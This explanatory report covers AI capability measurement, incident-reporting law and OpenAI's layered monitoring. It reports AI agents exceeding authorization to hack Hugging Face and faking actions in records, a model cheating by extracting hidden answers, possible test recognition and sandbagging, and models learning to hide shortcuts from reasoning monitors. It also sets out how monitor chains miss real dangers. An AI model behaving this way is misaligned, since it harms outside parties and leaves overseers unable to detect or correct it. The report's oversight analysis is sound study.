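| The UK AI Security Institute's test networks | A government body, if a company provides the model | Within weeks of release, in the latest case |
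| Time horizon | METR | At least one or two weeks after METR starts testing, and often much later |
| Remote Labor Index | The research groups that created it | After people have graded the work |

Computing capacity can give outsiders advance notice because large data centers take a long time to build. Researchers estimate a site's capacity from evidence such as satellite images and permits. To estimate the computing used to train a model, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's maximum speed, the fraction of that speed used, and the training time. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Such figures suggest what a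 company could train, but not how good the model will be, because better methods can produce a better model with the same chips.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR collects tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. It pays skilled people to do most of them, to find out how long each one takes, and then has a model attempt each task six times. It fits a curve to the results, which can take the form

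*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread.

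In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon measures how long a task takes people, and AI agents are usually several times faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* incorrectly describes the result as the model being able to work for at least 16 hours.

Sixteen hours was also about as far as METR could measure. METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

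In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models still did worse at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models were borderline above METR's standard, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

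### Two records of a fast year

The Remote Labor Index measures how often human graders judge an AI agent's freelance work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. It consists of 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, The Decoder reported. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 projects. By July 2026 the top score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

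The top score had doubled about every three months. An official who relied on July's figure in November would have underestimated the top score by a factor of 2.6. Part of the July increase may have come from better software around the models, and the November figure came from the company that sells the top-scoring model. The score also can't keep doubling, because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

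The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these tests, a 32-step attack that takes human experts about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also compromised a simulated industrial control system.

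AISI then built a much harder network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that security reviewers had checked its design and that nobody had planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra beat the network in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

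AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop it, and a setup error had given it extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that the public version could break into a well-defended company. But within eight months, the best models went from sometimes beating a weakly defended network to reliably beating the hardest one AISI had.

### How tests wear out

A test cannot measure further progress once models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

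Test questions can also leak into models' training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was a standard measure of coding ability until OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was no longer useful. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own software and 62.7% with neutral software, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The higher score may better indicate what the model can do with good tools, but the lower one allows a fairer comparison with other companies' models.

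METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

Models may also recognize a test and behave better than they otherwise would. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement if GPT-6 Astra didn't recognize the test, but the score alone doesn't show whether it did. Recognition matters less in tests of ability, because a model can't pretend to solve a problem, although it could fail on purpose.

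Combining many tests reduces the influence of any one of them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 points on Epoch AI's combined index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, though Fable led on software engineering. Newer models have since taken the lead. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two that topped the index, tasks from Epoch AI's own work. But none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

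### Models that outsiders can't test

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Axios didn't measure the gap, but its report implies that even a perfect test of every public model would understate what AI can do.

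The gap can also hide a change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. Including Anthropic's internal models makes continuing acceleration more likely and raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

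Outsiders can test AI companies' internal models if the companies let them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk study it published in the spring.

### How much of AI research does AI do?

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to building AI. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were doing three days of work for every day that its researchers worked.

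OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, covers how researchers divide their time, what agents cost compared with staff, and how many experiments the company runs. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

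Several of these figures count activity, which may grow much faster than progress. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, The Decoder reported, but that doesn't mean the company's models were improving eight times as fast. OpenAI cautions that its overall progress probably won't grow as fast as such figures.

Researchers disagree about how much employee productivity gains speed up overall AI progress. Anthropic estimated that its productivity had risen about fourfold with Mythos, and that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts this and guesses that progress would double if employees worked about five times as fast.

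Staff surveys are a weak substitute for direct measurement. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR noted that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had already saturated its tests. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

The best outside estimate comes from METR's autumn assessment. METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

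Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three regular measures: how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic published its current figures and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. That would improve on the situation CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes, in which the public evidence depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

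### What a random sample found in 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain's case counts had a similar weakness, because they included only people who got tested. Most of them were hospital patients, health workers or others with symptoms. The counts could rise simply because testing expanded, and they missed people who never felt ill.

On April 23, 2020, the UK government announced a survey that would test randomly selected households for the coronavirus, whether or not anyone felt ill. The Office for National Statistics, the University of Oxford and their partners began home visits in England three days later. Their first estimate, published on May 14, 21 days after the announcement, was that about 148,000 people in England outside hospitals and care homes had the virus at any one time, or 0.27% of that population. The plausible range was wide, 94,000 to 222,000, because only 33 of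 the 10,705 people sampled had tested positive.

The survey was still useful when people's testing habits changed. In late March 2022 it found that a record share of people in England, about 1 in 13, had the virus, even though reported cases were well below their January peak.

In a similar survey of AI, an independent body could grade a random sample of the tasks that employees give to internal models, so that companies could not choose flattering examples. Companies could still refuse to take part, as British households could, unless the law required them to participate. A few unreleased models might matter more than all the others, so evaluators would need a complete list of models as well as a sample of their work.

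### How accurate were the forecasts?

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted that this was true even at Anthropic. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, expected faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than developers achieved that summer. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up AI progress only slightly in 2026. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in METR's measure would slow in 2026 or 2027.

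| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Anthropic gave a figure of more than 80% for its own code in mid-2026 | Too early, probably by more than six months |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025 | About 75% | 10 points too high |
| AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | About 2 times at Anthropic, mostly because of AI | Probably too low |
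| Growth in time horizons slows in 2026 or 2027 | Still exponential in November 2026 | Not yet clear |

The two forecasts from 2025 overestimated how fast AI would advance. Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 underestimated it, as did AISI when it built its hardest network. These forecasts are too few to establish a pattern, but they show errors in both directions.

Greenblatt's record also shows that new data can mislead a careful forecaster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was little more than two hours, so he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. That correction was reasonable, but METR's results in 2026 were well above what he expected after making it.

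Whether a forecast was right can depend on the indicator. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. In that comparison, the tasks *AI 2027* expected agents to complete 80% of the time were more than 110 times as long as those they could actually complete at that rate. But Mowshowitz considers METR's estimate of research speed at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the same scenario.

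Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes, although they finished almost half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Real work includes some requests that nobody could fulfill as written, which keeps success below 80% even on short tasks. The 12-minute figure is more relevant to a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised, while the results on longer tasks matter more for judging what a determined attacker could do with repeated attempts.

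### Correcting quickly and planning ahead

These errors support Eisenhardt's preference for current figures over long-range forecasts, since frequent checks catch mistakes early. But a law or a safeguard can take a year or more to prepare, and the people preparing it have to guess what models will be able to do by then.

Suppose a law takes 18 months to take effect and models start with a 16-hour horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, by then. If it doubles every seven months, METR's older estimate, it will reach about 95 hours, or a little over two working weeks. Lawmakers can't know which is right, so they need rules that would work in either case.

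Measurements can sometimes give organizations lead time. In AISI's 2025 tests, models that anyone can download trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months, and AISI found in early 2026 that the gap had narrowed. When a closed model first beats one of AISI's test networks, defenders therefore have a rough idea of how soon attackers might have similar tools. AISI cautions that the gap doesn't show whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps.

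Rules can also depend on a measurement instead of a date. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company adopt common limits on its models and not cross them until it could understand and monitor AI well enough. One basis for the limits would be pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss figures but warned that the measure has drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. So a company could stay within a limit on loss while its agents became much more capable.

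## How soon do governments learn of a serious AI event?

Governments depend mainly on the companies involved to learn of events such as an AI model breaking into a company, because tests show only what a model might be able to do. The public learned who had attacked Hugging Face only when OpenAI announced it on July 21, 2026. Ten months earlier, California had passed a law meant to inform officials promptly about dangerous AI incidents, but state officials concluded that it did not cover this one.

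### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

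According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law define these incidents in the same way. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act's final amendments on March 27, 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*), but the act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

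The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Only a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines in days. The European Commission could not fine companies for breaking these rules until August 2, 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
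|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines under the Act possible a year later |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
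| What starts the clock | The company discovers the incident | The company determines that an incident has occurred | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |

New York's starting point comes from the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

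Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena concluded that the state laws arguably did not require a report. The attack had injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so only the rule on deception could have applied. OpenAI's agents had got around its restrictions, but nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. It was even harder to argue that the attack showed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

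Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, METR reported that agents had faked some of the actions in their records. The finding strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had risen.

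A company has to answer such questions to know whether it must report, although reports are meant to help answer them. New York's original bill would have avoided some of this difficulty. It covered cases where a model escaped or acted without a user's request, and a spokesman for the bill's author said it could include "events that haven't yet led to harm", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. That version might well have covered the attack, but New York later adopted California's narrower definition.

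A New York Times investigation found that the attack also fell into a legal gray zone in Europe, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release there (summarized in Parekh, 2026, *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*).

### When would each clock have started?

If all three rules had been in force and had covered what happened at OpenAI, their deadlines would have depended on which event counted as the company's discovery.

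| Event that starts the clock | New York (72 hours) | EU code (5 days) | California (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees the agents' message board (about May 26) | May 29 | May 31 | June 10 |
| Staff trace an alert to the agents (June 27) | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
| Staff find that agents have taken over the software store (July 5) | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |
| OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face (July 20) | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 |

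OpenAI made its announcement on July 21, before every deadline in the last row. If the reporting periods had started only when OpenAI understood what its agents had done, none of these rules would have required it to inform governments any sooner.

If the reporting clocks had started on June 27, New York would have received a report 11 days before the break-in and the EU nine days before. California's deadline would have fallen the day after the break-in began. But OpenAI's staff had just advised that the test need not stop, so they were unlikely to have determined that the event was a critical safety incident. New York's clock starts only after the company has interpreted the event, which is the step that went wrong at OpenAI. A company could also delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion.

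California's rule is more ambiguous. A company might reasonably claim to have discovered an incident either when it received the alert or when it understood what the alert meant, and at OpenAI those dates were more than three weeks apart.

Starting the clock at the first suspicion would solve this problem but could produce more reports than regulators can handle. Parekh reports that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. If companies had sent even 10,000 such reports to the European Commission's AI safety unit, which has about 40 people, each person would have had about 250 to read. Requiring a short notice for suspicious events and a full report only for serious ones seems a better compromise. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for cases where a detailed report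 would distract staff from stopping the harm.

### Deadlines don't help companies notice

Each of these deadlines starts when the company learns something, so it has no effect on an incident the company hasn't noticed. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A government might have waited 24 days for a report under a 15-day deadline, or 12 days under a three-day deadline.

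A shorter reporting deadline makes much less difference when an incident goes unnoticed for longer. The earliest of the three break-ins Anthropic announced in July had gone undetected for 12 to 16 weeks. With a 15-day deadline, the total delay would be 99 to 127 days. A three-day deadline would cut this by only about a tenth, to between 87 and 115 days. Anthropic would have saved far more time by checking its test records every week.

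SB 53 does little to make companies look for safety incidents. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but the law doesn't set a minimum standard for monitoring. Strict reporting rules can even discourage monitoring, since companies only have to report the incidents they find. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that careful monitoring doesn't put a company at a disadvantage.

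### What a report contains and who reads it

An incident report to California must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance. OpenAI could have met these requirements in a paragraph without mentioning the message board or the June 27 alert. Arnold and Llerena wanted companies to answer further questions, such as how they had detected the incident and whether they had seen anything similar before, and the answer to the latter turned out to be the most revealing in OpenAI's case.

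The emergency office may pass reports to the governor, legislators, other state agencies or the federal government, but it doesn't have to. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must produce an anonymized, aggregated summary each year, according to the text on Counsel Stack. There are good reasons to protect trade secrets and security weaknesses, but an anonymous annual summary won't help a company that needs to know this week whether its own agents have a problem that another company has reported. Anthropic began searching its own records within two days of OpenAI's public announcement in July.

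California also collects some information without waiting for an incident. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, companies above the revenue threshold must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This is a sensible way to learn about unreleased models, but a company may propose another reasonable schedule, and the law doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

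### Employees, journalists and prosecutors

Employees may know about a problem weeks before the company reports it. SB 53 protects certain workers who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An employee who saw agents using a message board in May might not have thought it that serious, and so might not have felt protected in reporting it.

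Journalists have uncovered events that companies had not announced. Mission Local recounts that Reuters tied OpenAI to another incident in May, in which agents took over a German website. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

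Prosecutors can demand records whether or not a company had a duty to report. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He then sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face attack, CalMatters reported on November 16 in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The case could eventually reveal why staff let the test continue in June, a question METR had agreed not to investigate. But the lawsuit came almost four months after OpenAI's announcement, so this route is suited to establishing responsibility rather than giving early warning.

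### What government testers can see

The UK AI Security Institute tests many leading models before or soon after their release. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, so it probably has more expertise than any other government body of its kind. It has no legal power to demand a model or inspect a company's records, so it relies on companies' cooperation.

Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops standards but does not regulate companies. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the center access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements are also voluntary, and the center started with much less money than the British body.

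The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, and fine companies that refuse. But its safety unit has only about 40 people, and the 60-member scientific panel that advises it on frontier models was not appointed until June 2026.

Like other outside testers, these bodies can examine a finished model to learn what agents might do, but this doesn't show them what agents are already doing inside a company. To find that out, a government would need access to the company's monitoring records or a quick report from someone with access.

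### Promises in Washington and a channel to Beijing

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

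1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the staff and auditors.

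These layers address real weaknesses. A team checking OpenAI's controls in June might have noticed that the company was not running its reasoning monitor on the hacking tests. But the reports go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to inform the government.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu reported that Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. One visible result was OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators in November.

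On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Little about its work has become public. Clayton's position may help the task force combine companies' information with intelligence about foreign AI programs. But a president cannot give a task force powers that Congress has not authorized, so the announcement did not by itself require companies to report anything.

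In September, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue between the two governments, Axios reported. When Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The channel could be valuable if, for example, an American company's agents attacked a Chinese network and Chinese officials suspected the US military. But American officials could explain the attack only if they knew about it. OpenAI could not have told them before July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

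### Are governments being left behind?

A New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews concluded that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking. Two members of Congress drafted a bill to require safety testing in April, on the day Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. Five months later, neither that bill nor dozens of others had advanced, and the chairman of the responsible House committee did not expect a vote until 2027. A British member of Parliament told the newspaper that governments think in years, not weeks or months.

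State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes waiting did harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits, and Wiener told Mission Local it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can test that claim, and Wiener was running for Congress when he made it. OpenAI had opposed both bills but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

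California has started to do more. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft AI safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). He also signed two laws on who may audit AI companies (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026), but one gives the state until 2029 to set up its register of auditors.

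Critics of early regulation argue that governments don't yet know enough to write good rules. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047, saying regulation should rest on evidence and take account of how people use a model. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised that reasoning in *California's AI Contradiction* and accused him of abandoning it in a later order. The EU's AI Act partly supports the critics. The Commission proposed it about 18 months before ChatGPT's release, with uses such as facial recognition in mind, and the EU has since had to delay some of its main provisions.

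SB 53's definition of an incident also aged quickly. Legislators chose it in 2025, and less than a year later it failed to cover the first major case. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) write that acting too early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws. One of them has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

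The argument for waiting is weaker for reporting rules than for rules on how to build a model. If a reporting rule is too broad, companies waste some time and officials read some useless reports, but nobody has to redesign a product. The failure of SB 53's definition also suggests making the rule easier to update, rather than having no rule. Arnold and Llerena would let a regulator revise the list of reportable events as new kinds appear, without needing a new law.

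The present rules put little burden on small firms. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes tens of thousands of advanced chips running for months, so the rules cover very few companies, and California reserves its most demanding duties for those with revenue above $500 million. Separate state rules may still burden companies that operate nationally, an objection the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, raised to California's auditing laws. Over time, though, a fixed computing threshold will cover smaller firms as chips get cheaper, and it may miss dangerous models trained efficiently enough to stay below it. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

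## Can AI systems help people follow events that move at machine speed?

Nobody could review everything that thousands of AI agents write and do, so AI companies use other AI models to review it. A known weakness of this arrangement is that people who supervise an automatic system often understand the situation less well than people who do the work themselves, and they need that understanding most when the system fails.

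### What supervising does to the supervisor

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating an industrial process can add to the problems of its human operator. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies. But an operator who rarely runs the plant by hand gets out of practice and, when an alarm sounds, has only a vague idea of what the plant has been doing. Telling operators to watch more carefully does not help much. The paper cites research in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened.

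She also described a difficulty that AI agents make worse. If a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more information more quickly than a person, no person can check each decision in real time. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, measured what happens when automation fails and people have to take over. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, a program that recommends choices, which later failed. Before the failure, the level of automation ranged from participants deciding alone, through shared control, to the program making every decision.

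After the program failed, participants with poorer situational awareness took longer to decide. Participants who had relied on the program had noticed the basic facts about as well as those who worked by hand, but they understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working out answers to passively receiving them. The loss of understanding was smaller when participants kept some control.

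Automation does not always have this effect. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a later experiment in which 30 people did a simulated control task with different kinds of help. They had better awareness and less work when the computer chose among the options. When the computer carried out the actions, performance improved while it was working, but recovery was harder when it failed. These were short laboratory tasks, so they can't establish how large the effect would be for someone who has supervised agents for a year. But *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies in three fields, concluded that the problems Bainbridge described had persisted even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

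### How a warning reaches a person at OpenAI

OpenAI extended its automated monitoring to more of its training and tests after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In the new system, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the model's internal activity every time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), a fuller account published in October, lists four automated layers that come before any human response.

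OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

A serious case should therefore lead to a pause within about an hour. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the agents' spread through Hugging Face's systems, which took nearly 13 hours. But the hour is counted from when the monitors flag the activity, so the target doesn't limit how long they take to notice it. An hour would also be too long if future agents could do the same damage in ten minutes.

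The pause rule partly solves Bainbridge's problem, because staff can stop the agents without first understanding what the agents are doing.

### Where the chain can still stall

False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous behavior is rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 agent runs are dangerous, and the first layer flags 95% of the dangerous runs and 1% of the harmless ones. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 real ones, so more than 99% of its flags will be wrong. If a second layer dismisses 98% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, people will receive about 29 alerts, about 9 of them real, which is a list they could take seriously.

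Each extra layer can also dismiss a real danger. Four layers that each passed on 95% of the dangerous runs would together pass on only 81%, and nobody would hear about the rest. This assumes that the layers make unrelated mistakes. If they all rely on the same misleading explanation by an agent, they may all make the same mistake, and adding layers will help less.

Staff may have trouble using their 30 minutes well. METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and still needed AI to get through the records, so someone who has just been paged will probably rely on the AI investigator's summary. If that summary describes a real attack as normal behavior in a hacking test, all three teams may believe it. OpenAI's staff seem to have made a similar mistake on June 27, even without an official-looking analysis to support it.

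The August announcement also leaves unclear whether one team can pause an activity when another objects. The research team will often have the most to lose from a pause. The Navy's rule that any sailor on deck can halt flights is clearer than saying that three teams are "expected" to pause. Someone must also be awake to receive alerts. The intrusion at Hugging Face happened largely over a weekend, and the company has changed its system so that a serious warning pages someone within minutes on any day.

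Finally, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, their success on the July records is weak evidence that they would catch something new. The October account lists tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current activity and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. The fairest test uses attacks that the monitors' designers have never seen.

### When models stop writing down their shortcuts

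Much of this monitoring depends on models writing down what they are doing. According to OpenAI, one agent wrote during the July attack that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token" and that this was "arguably unauthorized". A monitor that saw only the agent's commands would have had to infer this. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading a model's reasoning could catch far more cheating than reading its actions and outputs alone, and that even a weaker model could do the reading.

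Baker and colleagues also warned that training could teach models to hide their intentions. Google later found that this had happened by accident in one small training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty if it stops taking shortcuts or stops mentioning them.

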